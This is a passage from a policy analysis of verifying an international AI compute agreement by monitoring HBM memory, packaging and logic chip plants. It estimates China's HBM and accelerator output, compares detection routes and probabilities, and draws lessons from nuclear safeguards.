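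The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* relays an older SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. Each accelerator uses eight stacks, so two million would be enough for at most 250,000, and only if none were lost in packaging. At a packaging yield of 70 percent, they would be enough for 175,000.

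Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026. These are 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Four 24-gigabyte stacks could provide that much memory, so the estimate is consistent with an output of well under two million stacks.

The estimates below start from wafers and apply the conversion formulas given earlier. They assume 500 DRAM dies per wafer, eight dies per stack, eight stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 70 percent. They follow Epoch AI in treating HBM capacity forecasts as year-end figures and allowing five months from wafer start to finished accelerator. They also assume that capacity rises steadily between year-ends.

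The middle case uses Wang and colleagues' capacity forecast and assumes that yield rises by five percentage points a year. The low case delays most of the expansion by about a year and holds yield at 20 percent. The high case starts from OhmyNews' report that CXMT plans to devote 20 percent of its 2026 DRAM capacity to HBM, or 60,000 wafers a month at its three operating fabs, and assumes that yield reaches SK hynix's current level by 2028.

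| Case | HBM wafers a month, end of 2026 / 2027 / 2028 | Memory yield, 2026 / 2027 / 2028 | Accelerators, 2026 | Accelerators, 2027 | Accelerators, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15,000 / 30,000 / 55,000 | 20% / 20% / 20% | 82,000 | 220,000 | 430,000 |
| Middle | 30,000 / 55,000 / 100,000 | 25% / 30% / 35% | 145,000 | 630,000 | 1.4 million |
| High | 60,000 / 100,000 / 150,000 | 30% / 50% / 70% | 275,000 | 2.0 million | 4.8 million |

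These figures are the most accelerators that all Chinese designers together could build using only Chinese HBM. If each accelerator had four stacks instead of eight, the figures would double. CXMT's dies may also be larger than assumed here, which would reduce every figure.

The middle case is close to Epoch AI's model for 2028. Epoch AI values ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply that year at over $40 billion, assuming $15 a gigabyte, which implies at least 11 million 24-gigabyte stacks for Huawei. The middle case gives a total of 15.9 million stacks. At the 65 percent share Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would get 10.3 million of them, plus whatever XMC made. Both calculations use the same SemiAnalysis wafer forecast, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

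None of these figures includes accelerators without HBM. Based on a target that Tom's Hardware reported, Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will be 950PRs, which use LPDDR-like memory. Most of the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained unofficially, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

### What limits Chinese output

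Memory is the main limit today. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Chinese designers have raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50 percent in two months as HBM became more expensive. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT. Strong demand could also raise prices, but a shortage of HBM better explains why Huawei chose to put lower-bandwidth memory in half its accelerators.

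Logic dies are unlikely to limit China's AI chip production before 2029. Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, and about 137 such dies fit on a wafer. If only 30 percent of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would still be enough to start 4.9 million packages a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a lower figure for SMIC's 2026 capacity, 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, including much older processes. Even a third of that capacity would provide dies for far more packages than Chinese HBM can supply in 2026.

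Packaging is likely to be the next limit. In the high case, HBM output would exceed SJ Semiconductor's present capacity (a rough estimate) in 2027. In the middle case, it would reach that capacity in 2028, about when the new plants are due. Li (2026) argues in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that the bottleneck is already shifting toward packaging and testing. That seems premature given the price of HBM, but the two limits are closer together in China than the attention to HBM suggests.

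### If China joined and declared its plants

Under an agreement that included China, inspectors would have a manageable number of memory plants to visit at first. CXMT, YMTC, XMC and Fujian Jinhua have eight running fabs between them, and only CXMT and XMC are known to have HBM lines running or under construction. Seven more fabs are planned or under construction. Samsung and SK hynix also run large memory plants in China, and the declaration would have to include them.

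Packaging would be harder to cover. SJ Semiconductor may do nearly all of the 2.5D work today, but in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, Li (2026) counts 20 Chinese packagers moving into advanced packaging.

Comparing one company's records with another's would be less useful in China than elsewhere. State investors hold over 30 percent of CXMT, and only a street or a wall separates its Hefei plant from two packaging and testing companies. One of them, Xinfeng, gets over 99 percent of its revenue from CXMT. If the state wanted to hide a batch of stacks, it could probably have both companies leave it out of their records. Inspectors would therefore have to count the dies themselves, though one resident team could watch the whole cluster.

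The uncertainty in an HBM account would grow with output. The table compares how many accelerators a one-percentage-point error in yield could hide if China joined with the total that nobody would count if it did not. Both rows for each case allow for packaging losses but not for a shortage of packaging capacity.

| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, China inside | 4,100 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
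| Low, China outside | 82,000 | 220,000 | 430,000 |
| Middle, China inside | 5,800 | 21,000 | 40,000 |
| Middle, China outside | 145,000 | 630,000 | 1.4 million |
| High, China inside | 9,100 | 41,000 | 69,000 |
| High, China outside | 275,000 | 2.0 million | 4.8 million |

Epoch AI puts the 950DT at 1 petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic. If it is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic and runs at half its peak, about 51,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. By 2028, an error of one percentage point in the yield estimate would hide most of those chips in the middle case and all of them in the high case. Inspectors could count the scrap instead of estimating yield, but in the middle case they would have to account for about 20 million failed dies a month in 2028.

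People who expect China's HBM to stay years behind can point out that low yields make cheating easier to detect, because more wafers are needed for the same output. At a yield of 25 percent, making the HBM for enough eight-stack accelerators for that run would take about 37,600 wafers. Spread over a year, those wafers would fill 125 of the 14,000 carriers that CXMT would start each month if it ran 350,000 wafers a month. If none of CXMT's fabs were allowed to make HBM, inspectors who opened 100 random carriers each month would have a 59 percent chance of finding HBM in any one month and would almost certainly find it within the year.

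That advantage would disappear if China caught up. Huawei plans an accelerator four times as fast as the 950 for late 2028. If each one used the same number of stacks and the memory yield were 50 percent, the run would need only about 4,700 wafers. Those wafers would fill 16 of the 20,000 carriers each month, and the same sampling would have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one of them in a year. Inspectors would have to open about 250 carriers a month to raise that chance to 90 percent.

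Accelerators without HBM would be a larger gap in HBM monitoring from the first day. The 950PR uses the same processor as the 950DT, so 750,000 of them could support more than 14 such runs at once, if the software and network could use them efficiently. The 950PR's lower memory bandwidth would not prevent this, because the chip needs only about 310 operations per byte to stay busy in 16-bit arithmetic, and the large matrix multiplications in training provide far more. An agreement with China would therefore need to count Ascend processors, either at SMIC or at the packaging plants, as well as HBM.

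### If China stayed outside

If China did not join, inspectors could still monitor almost all of the world's HBM, but they would have no direct knowledge of what China made. How much this gap would reduce assurance depends on what the agreement is meant to limit.

The gap would grow quickly if measured by capacity. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. The gap matters much less if measured by computing power. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 0.5 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028, because NVIDIA's accelerators are improving faster than Huawei's.

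Those percentages assume that everyone else keeps producing freely. If the other parties cut their production to a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028, Huawei's output would equal about 10 percent of theirs. If they stopped completely, every new accelerator in the world would come from uninspected plants. China could also sell stacks to a party that wanted to cheat, and inspectors would have no Chinese sales records to check.

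An agreement that tried to rule out any secret run of 10²⁶ operations would have failed already. Even in the low case, China's HBM output in 2026 would be enough for more than one such run. In the middle case, it would be enough for nearly three runs in 2026 and 27 in 2028.

Epoch AI gives the strongest reasons to think the gap will last. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and will probably not match TSMC's transistor density before 2030, so Huawei's accelerators should stay three to four years behind NVIDIA's. Even if China started two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and used 30 percent of them for HBM, Huawei's output that year would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028. Huawei's software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run.

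People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*, and Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research calls its HBM "unproven at scale". Earlier in 2026, industry sources cited in Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* thought CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce even HBM3 that year.

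The main evidence that the gap is closing fast is CXMT's pace. It produced its first HBM3E about two years after SK hynix and Samsung began selling theirs, and it has more money than it needs to expand. Wccftech's *China's AI accelerator industry is nothing without access to foreign HBM* cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that China could move up to HBM3E by 2026 and concluded that the shortage would be short-lived unless governments acted. CXMT's samples support that date, but the company has not yet shown that it can produce HBM3E in volume. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 has China making 600,000 HBM wafers a month, more than the 400,000 to 500,000 that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron have now.

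The two sides are partly measuring different things. Huawei can remain far behind NVIDIA while Chinese HBM output grows nearly tenfold, as it does in the middle case between 2026 and 2028. A government worried about economic competition would look at the gap with NVIDIA, but growth in Chinese output matters more for verification, because the number of accelerators needed for a prohibited run does not rise when NVIDIA's products improve.

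Monitoring the foreign makers would still constrain China for a while. Epoch AI attributes about 510,000 of Huawei's 2026 accelerators to foreign HBM, more than twice as many as it attributes to Chinese HBM. Inspectors could cut off most future supply of foreign HBM to Huawei by ensuring that stacks reached only declared packaging plants, but this would not affect stacks already in China. In the middle case, Chinese plants could replace the foreign supply during 2027, so the constraint would probably last one or two years.

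## Judging whether memory and packaging monitoring can replace fab monitoring

A party that wants undeclared accelerators will choose whichever route inspectors are least likely to notice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways to make chips in secret. An operator can under-report a declared plant's output, use undeclared machines in a declared plant, or run an undeclared plant. An accelerator allows more combinations, because its processor, memory and package can each come from a declared or an undeclared source.

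### Routes to an undeclared accelerator

The table covers the case where every chip-making state has joined the agreement. Memory monitoring means full accounting at HBM plants and random sampling at other DRAM fabs. Packaging monitoring means accounting at declared packaging plants, and logic monitoring means counting AI processor dies at declared logic fabs.

| Route | Memory monitoring | Packaging monitoring | Logic monitoring |
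|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared processors with HBM from declared makers | Yes, stacks would be missing | Only if a declared plant joins them | Yes if the dies came from a declared fab, no if a hidden fab made them |
| Processors from declared fabs with undeclared HBM | Partly, through sampling at DRAM fabs | Only if a declared plant joins them | Yes, dies would be missing |
| Every step undeclared | No | No | No |
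| A design without HBM | No | Rarely | Yes, if the count includes such chips |
| HBM stocked before the agreement | Only if inspectors can check the opening declaration | Only if a declared plant joins them | Yes, unless the party also stocked dies |
| Working accelerators reported as scrap | No | Yes | No |

Monitoring logic fabs covers the most ways of making AI accelerators, because every accelerator needs a processor, whatever memory it uses. It misses processors from a hidden fab or an old stockpile. Memory monitoring could still catch a party that had a hidden logic fab but no memory maker of its own.

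Packaging monitoring looks weak in most rows because a party that can convert a display factory to packaging has little reason to use a declared plant. It mainly detects cheating by operators of declared plants, and it is the only measure that would detect an operator who records working accelerators as failures.

Visits to declared plants cannot detect production if every step is hidden elsewhere. To find undeclared fabs, Baker suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring suppliers' sales, and carrying out challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. A register of bonders would also help detect hidden production.

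### How the chances of detection combine

If several kinds of monitoring work independently, a party escapes only by getting past all of them. The combined chance of detection is one minus the product of the chances of being missed:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − memory chance) × (1 − packaging chance) × (1 − logic chance)

Harack and colleagues give an example with two mechanisms, one that a cheater evades 20 percent of the time and another that a cheater evades 5 percent of the time. A cheater would evade both in only 1 percent of attempts.

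Nobody has measured the chance that monitoring chip plants would detect a given diversion. For illustration, suppose the chance is 60 percent for memory monitoring, 50 percent for packaging monitoring and 70 percent for logic monitoring, wherever each applies.

| Route | Memory and packaging | Logic only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted dies and stacks, joined at a declared plant | 80% | 70% | 94% |
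| Diverted dies and stacks, joined on a hidden line | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Diverted dies, with no HBM or with old HBM, on a hidden line | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Dies from a hidden fab and diverted stacks, joined on a hidden line | 60% | 0% | 60% |

Monitoring memory and packaging together is more likely to detect a violation on the first route than monitoring logic alone. But a party that knows the rules will instead choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors watch only memory and packaging, that chance is zero, and better memory accounting would not raise it.

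The formula also assumes that the mechanisms fail for unrelated reasons. This is reasonable when the memory comes from South Korea, the processors from Taiwan and the substrates from Japan, but not when one state controls the memory maker, the logic fab and the packaging plant. That state can falsify all three sets of books and warn all three plants before a visit.

Suppose such a state has a 20 percent chance of coordinating the deception so well that every inspection fails, while each kind of monitoring, taken alone, has the same overall chance of success as before. On the first route, the combined chance then falls from 94 percent to about 79 percent. In the worst case, every batch that gets past the logic inspectors also gets past the others, so memory and packaging inspectors add nothing and the combined chance is 70 percent.

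Baker counts at least five layers of defense against the secret possession and use of many AI chips. Besides factory inspections, they include searches for undeclared data centers and tips from people who know about a violation. A state that has falsified its factory records still has to hide a data center, so searches and tips are probably more independent of those records than a second factory inspection would be.

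### Where nuclear safeguards begin

The IAEA also had to choose a stage of production at which to start counting. Its full accounting rules start after mining. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, they apply once nuclear material "of a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or for enrichment leaves the plant or process that produced it. For decades the agency took this to mean the output of conversion plants, which turn uranium into the compound that enrichment plants use.

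The wording suggests that the drafters chose that stage because converted uranium is ready to be enriched or made into fuel and passes through fewer plants. Ore and ore concentrate need more processing first, and inspectors would also have had to visit mines and mills to count them.

That choice left a gap at the start of the fuel cycle. States had to report exports and imports of uranium concentrate (yellowcake) intended for nuclear use, but did not have to account for all their holdings. The Stimson Center wrote in 2015 that several proliferators had exploited weak controls on ore and yellowcake to obtain uranium. A state could feed such uranium into an undeclared conversion or enrichment plant, and the accounts at its declared plants would still balance.

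The IAEA has widened the rules in stages. A voluntary protocol from 1997 added annual reports on uranium holdings and gave inspectors access to more places. The version the UK government (2018) agreed with the agency covers the location, status and annual production of British mines and concentration plants that supply states without nuclear weapons. In 2003 the agency reinterpreted the starting point of safeguards to include purified uranyl nitrate, which is produced earlier in the process. This brought a Canadian refinery at Blind River under safeguards for the first time, but not the tens of thousands of yellowcake drums stored there. By 2015 the agency was considering including some yellowcake too, because suppliers had begun advertising a product pure enough to make directly into fuel.

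An HBM agreement would also have to choose where full accounting begins. A DRAM die with finished vias is like converted uranium because it is ready for stacking, while ordinary DRAM is like yellowcake. The vias are therefore a natural place to start. The starting point would have to move if designers found good ways to train models with other kinds of memory, which would make that memory more useful, as better processing did for yellowcake.

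It would also have to move faster than the nuclear rules did. The IAEA's basic rules date from 1972, and the reinterpretation came 31 years later, while a generation of accelerators lasts a year or two. Baker notes that changes such as new inspection technology needed only a majority vote, whereas expanding the scope of inspections required ratification by national legislatures and took years longer. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can propose new definitions for production monitoring. Its director can also make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last 30 days, but only to the limits on training, cluster size and research. A sensible amendment would extend those emergency powers to the list of monitored components.

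The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. Every nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, but an accelerator can work without HBM, so the processor die is a closer equivalent to nuclear material than the memory is. Nuclear inspectors can also look for particles that enrichment plants release, which may reveal undeclared work. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI, so gaps in chip records would be harder to fill by other means.

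### Access, cost and the host states

Logic fabs are probably the hardest of the three kinds of plant to open to inspectors, because a leading-edge fab's manufacturing methods are among the most valuable secrets in the industry. Baker suggests measuring output with instruments fitted to chip-making machines or their power supply. These could count wafers without exposing much about the process. But TSMC makes phone processors in the same fabs as AI chips, so inspectors would also have to look at the dies or the masks to know which wafers to count.

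Full accounts at an HBM plant would reveal its yields, but sampling at an ordinary DRAM fab would not. Inspectors at packaging plants would learn which customers were preparing new products and in what volumes, but they could do most of their work by counting finished parts.

Governments may object even to modest access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that states may see verification as a threat to their security or as interference in domestic matters, and that even basic information on computing capacity can reveal other secrets. Harack and colleagues add that using several mechanisms together may harm a state's security more than using any one alone. Monitoring all three kinds of plant would therefore be harder to negotiate, even though it would detect violations better.

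No one has published a cost estimate for monitoring memory and packaging. The closest is Baker's rough calculation of what it would take to inspect AI chips, mostly in data centers. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation among 2.5 billion chips. The IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year and perhaps 140,000 other items. Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that, as a share of the world economy, the inspections would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's.

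Visiting 100 memory, packaging and logic plants once a month would take 1,200 visits a year, about two-fifths of the roughly 2,900 inspections the IAEA carried out annually in 2019 and 2020. Keeping accounts at HBM plants would also require resident staff to watch the scrap. Even so, cost is unlikely to determine which plants to monitor.

The position of the host states matters more. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, whose members would pay its regular budget. South Korea and Taiwan, which host most of the plants, would start without a vote and would have to open their most important export industry to inspectors under rules written by two larger powers. South Korea can at least sign the treaty and bargain over its terms, and it might reasonably demand a council seat in return. Taiwan would have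 to rely on a special arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities.

Any of these schemes would give China assurance about foreign memory makers, but China would also have to open its own plants to inspection. If the agreement covered only HBM and packaging, China could keep foreign inspectors out of SMIC, which might make it more willing to join. But the other parties would then have no count of the Ascend processors that use other memory.

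### Halting production as a last resort

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking failed, the parties could stop making AI chips altogether, because few plants would have to close. This gives an agreement a fallback that does not depend on accurate tracking.

A complete shutdown of a logic fab would be easy to confirm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity monitoring, and a plant that normally draws 200 megawatts could hardly run unnoticed. But a shutdown would also end the fab's production of phone and server processors, which few governments would accept for long. A realistic halt would therefore apply only to AI chips. The fab would keep running, and only inspectors inside could tell what it was making.

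Memory has the same problem. A DRAM fab that stops making HBM will probably switch to ordinary DRAM and look the same from outside. Inspectors can more easily confirm that a packaging plant is idle by visiting it, but another plant could be running at an undeclared site. A halt on AI chips alone is meant to remedy a failure of monitoring, but verifying the halt would require much of the same monitoring.

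A halt would also have to cover unfinished goods, because HBM takes more than two quarters to make. A plant that ships a million stacks a month has roughly six million in progress at any time, enough for about 675,000 B300s if its operator were allowed to finish them after the halt. Work would have to stop on wafers and stacks at every stage, and inspectors would have to seal and count them.

The argument also assumes that no one can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain true for some years. The assumption is convincing for fabs that use EUV, since ASML knows where all its machines are, but less certain for older processes. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors without EUV, and at the yields assumed earlier for China, about 3,500 wafers, or only about 300 a month for a year, would supply enough of them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

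A secret fab of that size would still need lithography machines, etchers, many other tools and experienced engineers to run them. A party that already owned a declared fab could far more easily divert wafers from it. Three hundred wafers are about 0.5 percent of the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. So even if Koopmanschap and Barten are right about secret fabs, inspectors would still need to account accurately for the wafers made at declared fabs.

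If nobody can build a secret logic fab, the case for logic monitoring is stronger, because every new accelerator must then contain a processor from a known fab. A good count of the processors made at known fabs would cover designs with and without HBM. There is no equivalent argument for packaging or memory stacking, because a small secret line for either looks feasible.

### Accelerators that already exist

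No form of production monitoring can account for accelerators that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

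A million missing chips about as fast as an H100 could carry out about 38 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each. At half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 could perform about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so each run would take about 26,000 chips. The owners would still have to bring the chips together and connect them, and many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have nothing to hide.

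Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI identified facilities that house 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. A party could divide 26,000 H100s among three sites and keep each below that size. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 260 H100s, and 100 of them fit in a 12-meter container with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

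The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues handles existing chips separately from production. Each party would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage their parts without permission. The salvage restriction would also help memory monitoring, because brokers already sell HBM from old accelerators.

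Monitoring production is still useful, although the existing stock of chips makes it insufficient by itself. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship in 2027. If its definition is similar to Epoch AI's, one more year of uncontrolled production would more than double the number of chips that inspectors have to find. The existing chips will also matter less over time, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip works for only a few years. A party could keep some in storage for longer, but they would fall further behind new designs.

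### Replacement, supplement or all three

The case for replacing logic monitoring depends mainly on access. An inspectorate could start with the three main HBM makers while governments were still negotiating over TSMC's trade secrets. Memory controls can also constrain a state outside the agreement, which logic fab inspections cannot do. Inspectors cannot enter SMIC's fabs without China's consent, but memory controls can stop foreign HBM from reaching Huawei.

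That leverage will weaken as Chinese memory replaces foreign supply, probably within one or two years. It also depends on every supplier continuing to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are difficult to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Replacing fab monitoring with memory and packaging monitoring would also leave at least two routes open from the first day, because a country could design chips that don't need HBM or use memory it bought before the agreement. The substitution is defensible only as a temporary measure, for an agreement that limits very large training runs and whose parties have few accelerators without HBM.

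If memory monitoring supplements logic monitoring, those routes matter less, because inspectors at the logic fabs count the processors in any case. Memory monitoring provides a second count from different companies, usually in a different country. If TSMC's records showed processors for 100,000 B300s while the memory makers had shipped stacks for 110,000, inspectors could start by tracing the stacks for the other 10,000. This check works best for American designers' accelerators, whose parts come from independent companies. The second count would be much less independent for accelerators made entirely in China.

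Packaging inspections add less against a determined state, which can hide a packaging line, but they make the other two accounts more useful. Dies and stacks come together at the packaging plant, so inspectors there can check both suppliers' figures against the same finished product. The strongest arrangement is therefore the one Scher and colleagues propose, which monitors all three steps. Monitoring does not have to be equally strict at each step. Inspectors could count every AI processor and HBM stack, sample wafers at ordinary DRAM fabs, and concentrate on finished and failed packages at the packaging plants.

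Harack and colleagues recommend introducing verification gradually, and memory would be a practical place to begin. However, a party could stockpile processors before logic monitoring starts, so the first declaration should include processor dies as well as HBM, even if inspectors cannot yet enter the fabs that made them.
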